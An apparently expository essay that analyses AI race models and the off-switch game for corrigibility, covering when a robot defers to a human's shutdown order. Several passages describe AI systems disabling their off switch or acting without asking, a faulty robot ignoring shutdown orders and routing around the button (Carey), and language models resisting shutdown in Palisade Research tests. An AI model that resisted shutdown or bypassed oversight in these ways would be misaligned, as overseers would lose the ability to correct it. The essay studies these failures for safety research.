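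A modeller can drop any of these assumptions separately. A government may not know how far its rival has got. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) report in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that Albert Einstein later wrote that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known the Germans would fail to build one. A government may also be unsure how dangerous the technology is. Or it may know both and still be unsure what its rival believes, in which case the facts are not common knowledge. Better information about capabilities can make a race more dangerous, while better information about a rival's conduct makes it safer, so the effect of a transparency proposal depends on what it would reveal.

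### Learning who is ahead

Armstrong and colleagues vary what teams know about capabilities and keep everything else fixed. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

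A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e stands for enmity, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team can gain at most 1 point by abandoning all safety, so when μ is high, capability matters more than reducing safety.

Suppose two teams are racing, with e = 1 and μ = 2. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose full safety. Cutting safety from 1 to 0.9 would raise a team's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points, but it would also add a 10 per cent chance of disaster to the half of races the team would have won anyway, leaving it slightly worse off overall.

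If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that number. A weak team takes large risks because they seldom matter to it, since it wins only when its rival is even weaker. The winner's capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the chance of disaster is one in three.

If both teams know both capabilities, only the gap between them matters. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.8. The laggard can overtake it by choosing slightly less than 0.5, which gives it a nearly even chance of a working AI instead of a certain loss. The leader can prevent this only by cutting its safety to 0.3, where the laggard cannot overtake it even with no safety. The leader then wins, but its AI has a 70 per cent chance of causing disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible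 gaps, the chance of disaster is 5 in 12.

The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know nothing. A team that knows nothing has to decide whether to cut corners by considering every gap it might face, including many where cutting corners would not change the winner. A team with information can tell when it is weak or when the race is close, which is when cutting corners is worth the risk.

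Neither of the conditions in the other two columns is safer in every row. When teams know only their own capabilities, a disaster is likely only if both are weak, which quickly becomes rare as μ rises. When they know both capabilities, two strong teams can still end up in a dangerous race if their capabilities are close. But when enmity and μ are low, as in the last row, knowing both capabilities is safer than knowing only one's own.

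Adding teams usually increases the danger but can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. With e = 1 and μ = 10, the chance of disaster is then 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues do not conclude that regulators should break up large teams, because the new teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other.

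Several assumptions produce the finding that information is harmful. The team with the highest score always wins, so even a tiny lead decides a close race. Teams can't merge, make agreements, drop out, or use what they learn about a rival to improve their own safety methods. Every team also knows exactly how much danger each level of safety carries. The model therefore gives no reason to keep teams ignorant of that danger, although Armstrong and colleagues' phrase "the curse of too much information" might suggest otherwise.

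### When a small lead is not decisive

Emery-Xu and colleagues relax the assumption that the highest score always wins. Two states have capabilities and safety levels as before, but luck also plays a part. If a state's score is d higher than its rival's, it wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−md)).

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when m is 1 and a 73 per cent chance when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the leader becomes certain to win and the model becomes the same as that of Armstrong and colleagues.

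If capabilities are revealed, the states may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close together and cut safety drastically. The equations imply that two states with e = 1 that know they are equally capable both choose a safety level of 2/m when m is above 2. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent if m is 4 and 80 per cent if m is 10. If m is 10 but one state is known to be a full point ahead, the chance falls to about 18 per cent.

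Luck reduces the first of these dangers more than it reduces the others. In a close race, cutting corners is attractive only if a small improvement is likely to change who wins, so equal rivals quickly become more careful as m falls. States that know only their own capabilities respond more slowly. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with e = 0.9 and μ = 1.44, revealing capabilities makes the race safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above it.

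In both papers, states are safest when they do not know even their own capabilities. This result is of little practical use, as Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge, because real states have some idea of what they can do. Governments instead have to choose whether to keep their capabilities secret or reveal them, and the two papers can lead to opposite advice on that choice.

Public information is clearly riskier than private information only when enmity is high and capability matters a good deal more than cutting corners. Emery-Xu and colleagues say in summary that public information is less risky "except under high decisiveness", but high decisiveness alone isn't enough to make it riskier. In the last row of the table above, the better team always wins and public information is still safer. In their own main example, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give almost exactly the same danger,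 49.5 per cent, whether capabilities are private or public once m is infinite.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that races become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. If AI follows the same course, making companies' capabilities public could help early in the race and do harm near the end.

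Their historical evidence for the effects of secrecy is weaker. They match four cases to the four combinations of a small or large gap with private or public information. The public launch of Sputnik, for example, revealed a close race and made the United States hurry. But the missile race of the 1950s was mainly about how many missiles each side built rather than how safely it built them. They also count South Africa's secret nuclear programme as a close race without showing that it was close to any rival. Because they chose the cases to fit the model, the cases can illustrate it but can't test it.

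### A hundred confirmations

Both of these models assume that the states agree on the danger and that this agreement is common knowledge. Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) shows how much the assumption of common knowledge can matter. Two players have to act together, but only one of them learns which of two games they are in. Even if that player tells the other and they exchange many rounds of confirmations, they may behave quite differently from players who have common knowledge.

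The argument carries over to the two-country race. Suppose the cost of acceleration is equally likely to be 1 or 3, and only Country 1's scientists find out which. If the cost is 1, Country 1 accelerates, because that is its dominant strategy. If the cost is 3, its machine automatically sends Country 2 a warning. Country 2's machine confirms receipt, Country 1's machine confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. The machines send 100 messages on average.

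If the cost is 3 and both governments know it for certain, each should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will. But the following reasoning rules out restraint:

1. If Country 2 has received nothing, it is 99 per cent sure that the cost is 1 and that Country 1 is accelerating. It accelerates.
2. If Country 1 has sent a warning and received no confirmation, either the warning or the confirmation got lost. It is slightly more likely that the warning did, since Country 2 could send a confirmation only if the warning arrived. Country 1 therefore sees a less than even chance that Country 2 will hold back. It needs two thirds, so it accelerates.
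3. If Country 2 has received the warning but no reply to its confirmation, it is slightly more likely than not that Country 1 never got the confirmation. In that case Country 1 is accelerating, by step 2, so Country 2 accelerates too.
4. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages.

The governments therefore race even after 100 messages, although both know that the cost is 3 and each knows that the other knows. If they had learned this together in one room, mutual restraint would have been an equilibrium.

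The result also depends on the size of the cost. If the possible costs are 1 and 5 instead of 1 and 3, each country needs to be only 40 per cent sure that the other will hold back before it does the same. Country 1 puts the chance that an unconfirmed warning arrived at 49.7 per cent, so it can hold back without waiting for a reply, and Country 2 can hold back as soon as it gets the warning. The chain of reasoning therefore stops at step 2. It works only when racing is the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in this race requires a cost below 4.

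A real government is unlikely to reject the fiftieth confirmation because a fifty-first might have gone missing. Step 2 is more realistic, since a government that has sent a serious warning and heard nothing back has good reason to hesitate. The problem also extends beyond Rubinstein's machines. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on the same game, found that it persists when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. A series of two-way summits might therefore fail where a single meeting of every government would succeed.

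### Slightly different estimates of the danger

Governments could face a similar problem without sending any messages. They can only estimate the cost of acceleration, and two governments with their own experts will reach slightly different estimates. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) studies games in which chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with a small error. It proves that in games with two players and two options, players must choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink towards zero.

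Morris and Shin (2000) explain the result in *Global Games* with two investors. Investing is worth θ if both do it and θ − 1 if only one does, while not investing is worth 0. Investing is a dominant strategy if θ is above 1, and not investing is dominant if θ is below 0. If θ is between 0 and 1 and the investors know it exactly, there are two equilibria, one where both invest and one where neither does. If each investor instead observes θ with a small private error, each invests exactly when its estimate is above one half.

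The same calculation can be made for the AI race, though neither Abraham and colleagues nor van Damme and Carlsson make it. As before, a country should hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is above g/c, which is 2/c here. Suppose both countries hold back only when their estimates of c are above some cutoff, and one country's estimate is exactly at the cutoff. That country has no reason to think its rival's estimate is higher rather than lower, so it sees an even chance that the rival will hold back. It is indifferent only if 2/c equals one half, so the cutoff is 4.

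Countries can't use a lower cutoff because racing spreads upwards from the estimates at which it is dominant. A country with an estimate below 2 accelerates whatever its rival does. A country with an estimate just above 2 accelerates too, because its rival's estimate may well be below 2. If the estimates typically have errors of about 0.1, this first step rules out restraint for estimates up to about 2.2. The next steps raise the limit to 2.3 and then 2.5, and it ends up just below 4. Smaller errors make each step shorter but bring the final limit closer to 4.

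| Cost of acceleration | Both countries know the exact cost, and this is common knowledge | Each country has a slightly different private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | both accelerate | both accelerate |
| 2 to 4 | both hold back, or both accelerate | both accelerate |
| Above 4 | both hold back, or both accelerate | both hold back, or both accelerate |

Restraint is an equilibrium of the original race once the cost is above 2, but it is risk-dominant only above 4. Between those values, the countries can pause if they have exact shared knowledge of the danger, but the model predicts a race if they have slight private doubts about it, even doubts too small to measure.

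The last row shows how the RAND race differs from the investment game. Morris and Shin point out that the result depends on there being some chance, however small, that each action is dominant. In the RAND race, no level of risk makes holding back the best choice whatever the rival does. The argument for holding back at lower levels of risk therefore has no starting point, and "always accelerate" remains an equilibrium.

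That changes if a second accelerating country adds to the danger. If it adds a tenth as much as the first, holding back becomes dominant once c is above 20. Even a small chance of such a high cost starts the same reasoning in the other direction. As the errors shrink, the countries come to hold back whenever c is above 4/1.1, or about 3.6, and to race below that. If the second country adds half as much danger as the first, the cutoff is about 2.7. An assumption about what happens at a cost neither government expects can therefore determine what both do at the cost they think they face.

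Players can act on this result without following the whole argument. A government that has no idea what its rival will do could treat the rival's two choices as equally likely and reach nearly the same cutoff. But the theorem covers only two players with two options each. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, 2003) extends it to more players and options. There is still a single outcome when the errors are very small, but which one it is can depend on fine details of the errors. A race among several countries, or one with more than two speeds, might not have a cutoff that anyone could calculate in practice.

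### Inspection, disclosure and shared assessments

In these models, inspection changes what the players know but not their payoffs. Suppose the cost is 3 and a government thinks its rival has only a 20 per cent chance of holding back. Inspectors then report that the rival is holding back. If inspectors are right 90 per cent of the time, the government's confidence rises to 69 per cent, just above the two thirds it needs to hold back too. If they are right 85 per cent of the time, it rises only to 59 per cent and the government still accelerates.

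The rival must also know about the report, because it will hold back only if it expects the government to do so. A finding that inspectors deliver to both sides at once is therefore more useful than a secret intelligence report of the same quality. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that once each side is confident the other will hold back, a treaty strictly speaking needs no enforcement, because neither would gain by breaking it. In the low-cost race, where accelerating is dominant, the same inspection would not by itself change what either side does.

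Inspectors who check how carefully a rival is working may also find out how advanced it is. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, making capabilities public raises the chance of disaster from 33 to 42 per cent when e = 1 and μ = 2. But Armstrong and colleagues also warn that keeping capabilities secret can get in the way of building trust. Inspectors could reduce this conflict between secrecy and trust by reporting only whether each side is complying. That would help in the RAND race, where the countries lack trust, without telling close rivals that they are close.

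Rivals may also not believe what a country voluntarily discloses. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the Americans would give up. Instead, the Americans believed they were behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 they had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up. They suggest using disclosure to identify countries too far behind to win, and offering those countries technology or payments to stay out of the race.

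When a company warns the public that its own system can do something dangerous, it also tells competitors that the capability is within reach. The title of *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) suggests this problem.

Some private information, such as a state's intentions, can't be verified by inspection. In the game in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), one state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, and only that state knows whether it would use the advantage to violate another's sovereignty. It needs to show that it would not, whereas in the older deterrence models that the paper adapts, a state tries to show that it would fight. A promise of restraint isn't enough, because an aggressive state would make the same promise. The state has to do something that an aggressive state would lose too much by doing, such as giving up a capability that is useful mainly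 for attack.

Learning more about the danger can help or harm the countries, depending on how they would have behaved otherwise. Suppose the cost of acceleration is equally likely to be 1 or 5, and neither government knows which, so both treat it as 3, the average. If they trust each other, they hold back and get a payoff of 6 each. If a joint scientific panel reveals the cost before they choose, they still hold back when the cost is 5, but they accelerate when it is 1 and get a payoff of 5 each. Their average payoff falls to 5.5.

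If they don't trust each other, the panel clearly helps. Without it, each thinks the other is equally likely to accelerate or hold back, so both accelerate and get an average payoff of 3. With it, they still accelerate when the cost is 1, but a cost of 5 is high enough for them to hold back even with little trust. This raises their average payoff to 5.5. The low-trust case seems closer to relations between the United States and China.

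Unlike two equally good national panels, a joint panel can also remove the difference between the two governments' estimates. If both governments accept its estimate and mostly ignore their own, the argument that they must race at costs between 2 and 4 no longer applies. Morris and Shin use similar reasoning to explain why financial markets react strongly when a central bank announces something everyone already knew. Each trader learns from the announcement what the others now believe. A joint statement by two governments that AI is dangerous could matter in the same way, even if it contained no new science. At a cost of 3, though, it would only make a pause possible, since each government would still have to trust the other.

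## The off-switch game: one result under changing assumptions

Private information can cause problems even between players who want the same thing. In a *common-payoff game*, all players receive the same payoff but may know different things. The best-known example in AI safety is the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *The Off-Switch Game* to study whether a machine would let people switch it off. It might not, because a machine can rarely achieve its objective once it is off.

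The players are a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. She knows U, and the robot does not. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act without giving her a chance to stop it, for example by disabling its off switch. Both then get U.
- It can switch itself off. Both then get 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. She then lets it go ahead, so that both get U, or switches it off, so that both get 0.

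### Why deferring is never worse

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example of Russell's. Rob, a robot assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob defers to Alice by asking first, she says yes whenever the hotel is worth more than 0 to her. The chance of this is 60 per cent, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

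Deferring can't do worse than the other options in this game, whatever the robot believes about U:

1. If U is positive, a rational human approves. Deferring then gives U, which is as good as acting and better than switching off.
2. If U is negative, she refuses. Deferring then gives 0, which is as good as switching off and better than acting.
3. Deferring therefore gives the better of the two results for every value of U, so its average can't be lower than the average for either.
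4. If the robot thinks that U could be positive or negative, deferring has a higher average than both.

The advantage of deferring over acting is the harm that her refusals prevent. In the hotel example, she refuses 40 per cent of the time and avoids an average loss of 20 each time, so the advantage is 8. The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If Rob thinks the hotel is worth anything from −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the advantage is only 0.5. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by asking a rational human.

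The proof assumes that the robot and the human have the same payoff, that the human refuses exactly when the action would harm her, that her refusal takes effect, that asking doesn't reduce the payoff, and that nothing happens afterwards. Without these assumptions, step 1 or step 2 can fail. Uncertainty about U matters only for step 4. The rest of the set-up is for simplicity. Giving shutdown a value of 0 only fixes the scale. Deferring is at least as good as the alternatives for every value of U, so the shape of the robot's belief and its attitude to risk make no difference.

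### The human as a player or as a chance event

Suppose Alice still says yes 60 per cent of the time, but her answer has nothing to do with the hotel. Asking is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, which is less than the 10 that Rob gets by booking. In general, if the human approves with a fixed probability p, deferring is worth p times the value of acting plus (1 − p) times the value of switching off. This average can't be higher than the larger of the two values, so the robot never gains by deferring.

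Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it crucial that the human chooses according to what the action is worth to her, but she doesn't have to reason about the robot to do so. In their analysis, her behaviour is a fixed rule that gives a probability of approval for each value of U. An automatic cut-out that tripped exactly when an action was harmful would give the robot the same reason to leave it alone. The original result therefore depends on the link between the switch and the harm. As long as that link remained, a modeller could represent the human as a chance event. She has to be a full player only when the robot also has private information, because she may then learn something from its decision to ask.

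### When the human makes mistakes

A driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to nursery should not offer the child an off switch. The car has a good idea of what it should do, and the toddler's decision would tell it very little. To study the cases between a toddler and a perfect judge, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let the human approve an action with probability

1/(1 + exp(−U/β)).

She almost always answers correctly when β is close to 0, and only about half the time when it is very large. In between, she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake.

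If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the condition for deferring is simple. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that the robot defers if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

A robot with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20 therefore defers to a human whose β is at most 20. A human at that limit would approve an action worth −20 about 27 per cent of the time. Halving the robot's standard deviation to 10 divides the limit by four, to 5, and a human with a β of 5 would approve the same action less than 2 per cent of the time.

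Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a designer who responds by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence justifies makes it less useful. In their calculations, the human does best when the robot's uncertainty matches the evidence, and excess uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the robot to hold any belief about the action's value and the human to make any pattern of mistakes. It shows that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the human's chance of answering correctly in each case. The paper's printed condition for acting without asking contains an error and can never hold, but its definitions imply that the robot should act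 without asking if wrongful refusals would lose more value than correct refusals would save.

Suppose Alice answers wrongly with probability e, whether the hotel is good or bad for her. For the confident Rob, whose range is −10 to 90, asking her loses an average of 0.9 × 45 × e = 40.5e through wrongful refusals and saves an average of 0.1 × 5 × (1 − e) = 0.5(1 − e) through correct ones. Booking without asking is better once e is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent. For the less confident Rob, whose range is −40 to 60, the threshold is 8/26, or about 31 per cent.

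Only wrongful refusals can make Rob book without asking, because if Alice wrongly approves a hotel, the result is the same as if Rob had booked it alone.

Neth also arrives at 1.2 per cent, using a version in which Alice's answer may be misleading because Rob mishears her or because she is lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. Neth accepts the reply that a robot with good reason to be confident should sometimes overrule a mistaken human, provided its initial beliefs are sensible. But a robot with strange beliefs might be confident enough to go ahead, without asking anyone, with a climate plan that permanently turned the sky orange. The game was attractive because designers would not have to specify human values correctly in advance. If the robot's deference depends on its initial beliefs about those values, designers have to get the beliefs right, which is presumably just as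 hard.

The noisy-choice formula makes such cases look less worrying than Neth's fixed error rate does, because it assumes that people rarely make mistakes when the stakes are high. That assumption seems reasonable for hotels but doubtful for a large and unfamiliar plan, since the plans with the highest stakes may also be the hardest to understand.

### Learning and obeying

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem about the value of information, which I. J. Good proved in 1967. If f stands for an option and E for a piece of evidence, the theorem states that

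Σ P(E) × max E[f | E] ≥ max E[f],

where each maximum is over the available options. The left side is the expected payoff of someone who learns the evidence and then picks the best option, and the right side is the expected payoff of picking now. Learning can't lower the expected payoff, because a person who learns something can still choose what they would have chosen anyway.

A robot that defers gives up the freedom to decide for itself after hearing the human's answer. If Alice's error rate is 2 per cent, the confident Rob expects about 39.7 from deferring. If Rob could hear her answer and then decide, it would expect 40, because it would book regardless of what she said. Neth concludes that Good's theorem gives the robot a reason to listen to people but not necessarily to obey them.

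Neth also points out that some agents would rather not learn. Good's theorem assumes that an agent maximises its expected payoff and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes or can't assign precise probabilities may avoid evidence that could mislead it. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a real system has reason to expect that it will sometimes update incorrectly.

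This second objection is weak in the original game if the human's refusal takes effect automatically. The worst payoff is 0 if Rob asks and −40 if Rob books without asking, so an agent that cared only about the worst case would ask. The objection matters when the human's answers can mislead the robot, or when the robot makes the final decision after hearing them.

### A robot with the wrong model

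So far, the robot may have been overconfident, but it has understood what kind of thing the human values. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines robots with a programming error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider family of games in which a robot learns a human's goals from her behaviour.

In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the human knows the risky path's value. One robot in ten has a sign error that makes it think the risky path is worth either 2 or 54, so it always prefers that path. If the human orders it to shut down on the way, it continues, because it is sure that continuing is worth at least 2 and attributes the order to one of the rare mistakes it expects people to make. In 5 per cent of games the robot is faulty and the risky path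 is worth −50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Even with the best possible outcome in every other game, the average payoff is −1.05.

The earlier theorem does not help, because it assumes that the robot draws the right conclusions from the human's actions. Carey argues that this is a poor assumption for an off switch, which is meant to work when everything else has failed.

Carey then tries three repairs. If the programmers make the robot obey every shutdown order, the human can direct it to the safe path and shut it down if it goes the other way. This earns 1 with a sound robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if a faulty robot can find a route on which the button doesn't work, it takes that route, and the result is again a loss of 50. A large reward for shutting down makes even sound robots shut down, so they are useless. A reward equal to what the robot would have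 earned by continuing makes it roughly indifferent to shutdown, but then it will avoid the button for even the smallest benefit.

Carey would rather rely on one small, verified shutdown module than on a complete and error-free model of human values. This seems right as an engineering goal, but the alternative-route example shows that the module must also cover every way around the button.

### The cost of asking and the rounds that follow

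Asking takes up people's time. In the hotel example, the less confident Rob asks only if doing so lowers the payoff by less than 8, and the confident Rob only if it lowers the payoff by less than 0.5. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, imagine a household robot that asks for permission before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. It would never do anything its owner didn't want, but it would be so annoying that nobody would use it. A robot that asks only when it has real doubts would be more useful, and it could still shut down whenever its owner told it to. The original game can't show this difference, because the robot's only way to avoid asking is to bypass the switch.

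The original game also ends after one answer, so a robot that shuts down loses no later opportunities. Freedman and Gleave consider a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. The robot proposes the action worth −1, and the human tells it to shut down. It would obey in a one-round game, but with 99 rounds left it does better to skip that action, stay on and propose the other one.

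They solve this problem by giving the human a third answer, "wait". If another action might be worthwhile, she tells the robot to wait, so an order to shut down means that no other action is worthwhile. The robot then has no reason to stay on. The original result is therefore fragile in repeated games partly because the human has too few possible answers.

Other fixes conflict with each other. People find long plans hard to judge, so in a long game the robot has more reason to expect human mistakes and ignore orders. If it asks about one small step at a time, the answers are more reliable, but the burden of asking adds up.

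Freedman and Gleave find their robots' failures somewhat reassuring because the robots usually pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the action that the human has just refused. This depends on the robots believing the refusal. Carey's faulty robot, by contrast, carries out the harmful action after being ordered to stop.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another limit, which is that the human's answer is the robot's only source of information in their game. If Rob could learn as much from Alice's past bookings, then disabling the switch, reading the records and deciding alone would also be worth 18. If asking Alice lowered the payoff even slightly, deciding alone would be the better plan. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore lists the lack of other sources as a third condition for deference, along with well-calibrated uncertainty and a human whose decisions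 are informative.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The human in the original game knows everything that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption but keep everything else, including the rational human, the shared payoff and free answers. In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and her AI assistant has code that suits one version or the other. All four combinations are equally likely. She knows the version, and the AI knows the type of code. Running the code is worth:

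| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Human has version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Human has version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the AI always asks. If she has version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. The expected payoff is half of 2, which is 1.

The AI does better if it runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. Running the older code gives a payoff of 3 if the human has version 1.0 and −1 if she has version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly, so the average is 1. When the AI asks about the newer code, she approves if she has version 2.0, for a payoff of 5, and refuses if she has version 1.0, where the code would crash her computer. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4. No pair of strategies can do better, so an AI with exactly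 the same payoffs as the human will sometimes act without asking her, even though she is rational.

Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer in optimal play if the human knows everything it knows, even if neither of them knows the full situation. If the AI knows everything she knows, it never has to defer. Between these extremes, giving her more information can make it defer less. They show this with a second example, in which there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

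| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | 3 |
| **Version 2.0** | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of her version number, the AI does best to ask about both types of code. She refuses when the digit is 1 and approves when it is 2, and the expected payoff is 1. If she can see the whole number, she can do much better on type B code by approving it on version 1.1 and refusing it on 1.0. But she can't see the type of code, so if the AI also asked about type A, she would give the same answers, blocking a gain of 1 on version 1.0 and allowing a loss of 2 on version 1.1. The AI therefore runs type A code without asking and asks her only about type B. The expected payoff rises to 4/3, but the AI defers half as often.

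Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI may defer less when it has less information. A simple case shows why. The AI sees which of three equally common jobs it has, and the human knows which of two equally common kinds of user she is:

| | Routine job | Delicate job | Risky job |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User 1** | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| **User 2** | 3 | −1 | −5 |

The AI does routine jobs without asking and asks about delicate and risky ones, which user 1 approves and user 2 refuses. If it can no longer tell routine jobs from delicate ones, it has to treat them alike, and doing both without asking is better than asking about both, because user 2 would refuse the valuable routine jobs too. The AI now asks only about risky jobs, so it defers a third of the time instead of two thirds, because it can no longer recognise some of the cases where it needed advice.

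In the file-deletion game, the human learns from being asked that the code is for version 2.0. Deferring therefore works as a message, but she would learn nothing from it if the AI always asked. If the AI could tell her the type of code, she could make every decision herself, and the expected payoff would rise to 2. Full deference is always optimal when the AI can communicate everything it knows, but may not be when it can communicate only part of it. Garber and colleagues give examples in which letting the AI send one more message makes it defer less.

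These examples are constructed so that the AI bypasses the human only for her benefit. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a problem, because a payoff function may not capture everything she cares about, and she may value keeping control. Their results also show that giving the overseer more information, or the AI less, does not necessarily make the AI easier to switch off.

### Payoffs that are almost shared, and several robots

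The two payoffs do not have to match exactly. Suppose Rob gets a bonus of b from every booking, perhaps because its training slightly over-rewarded finished tasks. For a range of −40 to 60, booking without asking is worth 10 + b to Rob and asking is worth 18 + 0.6b, so Rob asks as long as b is below 20. For the confident Rob, the limit is 5. Uncertainty also protects against small differences in goals, but less so as the robot learns more. This argument does not cover an AI that cares about staying on for reasons of its own. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out a theorem by Elliott Thornley about how such agents try to prevent or cause their own shutdown.

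Agrawal and colleagues show that robots that would each defer to humans when alone may not defer when together. In their example, two countries' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. Each gets 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act at once. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. If the other system were switched off, each would get 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it would wait.

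With both systems running, this is a coordination game. Agrawal and colleagues apply a strict standard, calling the group incorrigible just because one equilibrium is for both to act. With these numbers, a system does best to wait if it thinks the other is more than one-third likely to wait, which is half the probability required in the high-cost race. The example still shows that testing each system alone would miss the problem.

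### Repairs

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), the human first tells the robot some of her preferences, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. The robot uses them to estimate what she values and then decides whether to defer. Benavoli and colleagues prefer this to the approach of Wängberg and colleagues, in which the robot learns nothing and a mistaken human behaves as if she wanted the worst result. Their objection to this treatment of mistakes is about realism more than results, because when there are only two answers, the wrong one is always the worst one.

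Benavoli and colleagues' main conclusion agrees with the original paper: if the human makes mistakes, a robot that is certain of her preferences never defers. They simulated 1,000 games, giving each robot 30 noisy comparisons. Robots that kept only a single best estimate of the human's preferences never deferred, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. The researchers take this as a reason not to rely on models that give no measure of uncertainty, such as standard neural networks. But the simulation is evidence against using a single estimate, and designers can also build neural networks that measure uncertainty.

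A second paper by Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, looks at a different source of apparent mistakes. They note that companies train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, usually without letting people say that they can't compare the two. Someone who has to choose anyway may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. The robot then has less reason to defer to her, because she looks error-prone. They propose letting people decline to choose, and using a model of preferences that can represent this.

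That paper also proposes giving shutdown orders absolute priority over the task, so that no task is valuable enough to outweigh them. If obeying an order only added a fixed amount to the robot's payoff, a sufficiently valuable task would outweigh it. Benavoli and colleagues suggest that a developer's instructions could rank above a user's in the same way. Current language models don't reliably follow such a ranking. In Palisade Research's shutdown tests, most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence.

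*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) develops a similar idea in more detail. The AI has five separate values, ranked in this order: deferring to the human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for failing to defer. In the one-round game, the AI therefore always defers, whatever each side knows and however often the human makes mistakes.

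This guarantee is stronger than the original because Nayebi's AI values deferring above all else, whereas Hadfield-Menell's robot defers when the human's answer is likely to improve the result. Nayebi's AI would therefore also defer to the toddler in the car. In the file-deletion game, if the AI couldn't tell the human which code it had, it would always ask and earn 1 instead of 7/4.

Ranking deference above the task also protects against some of the errors that Carey describes. An AI with a sign error in its task value would still defer, because the task ranks last, but a sign error in the value it places on deference would stop it from deferring. Nayebi proves that the probability of failure stays low when the AI learns its values imperfectly, but only if the errors are small, so the result does not cover a reversed sign on deference, the highest-ranked value.

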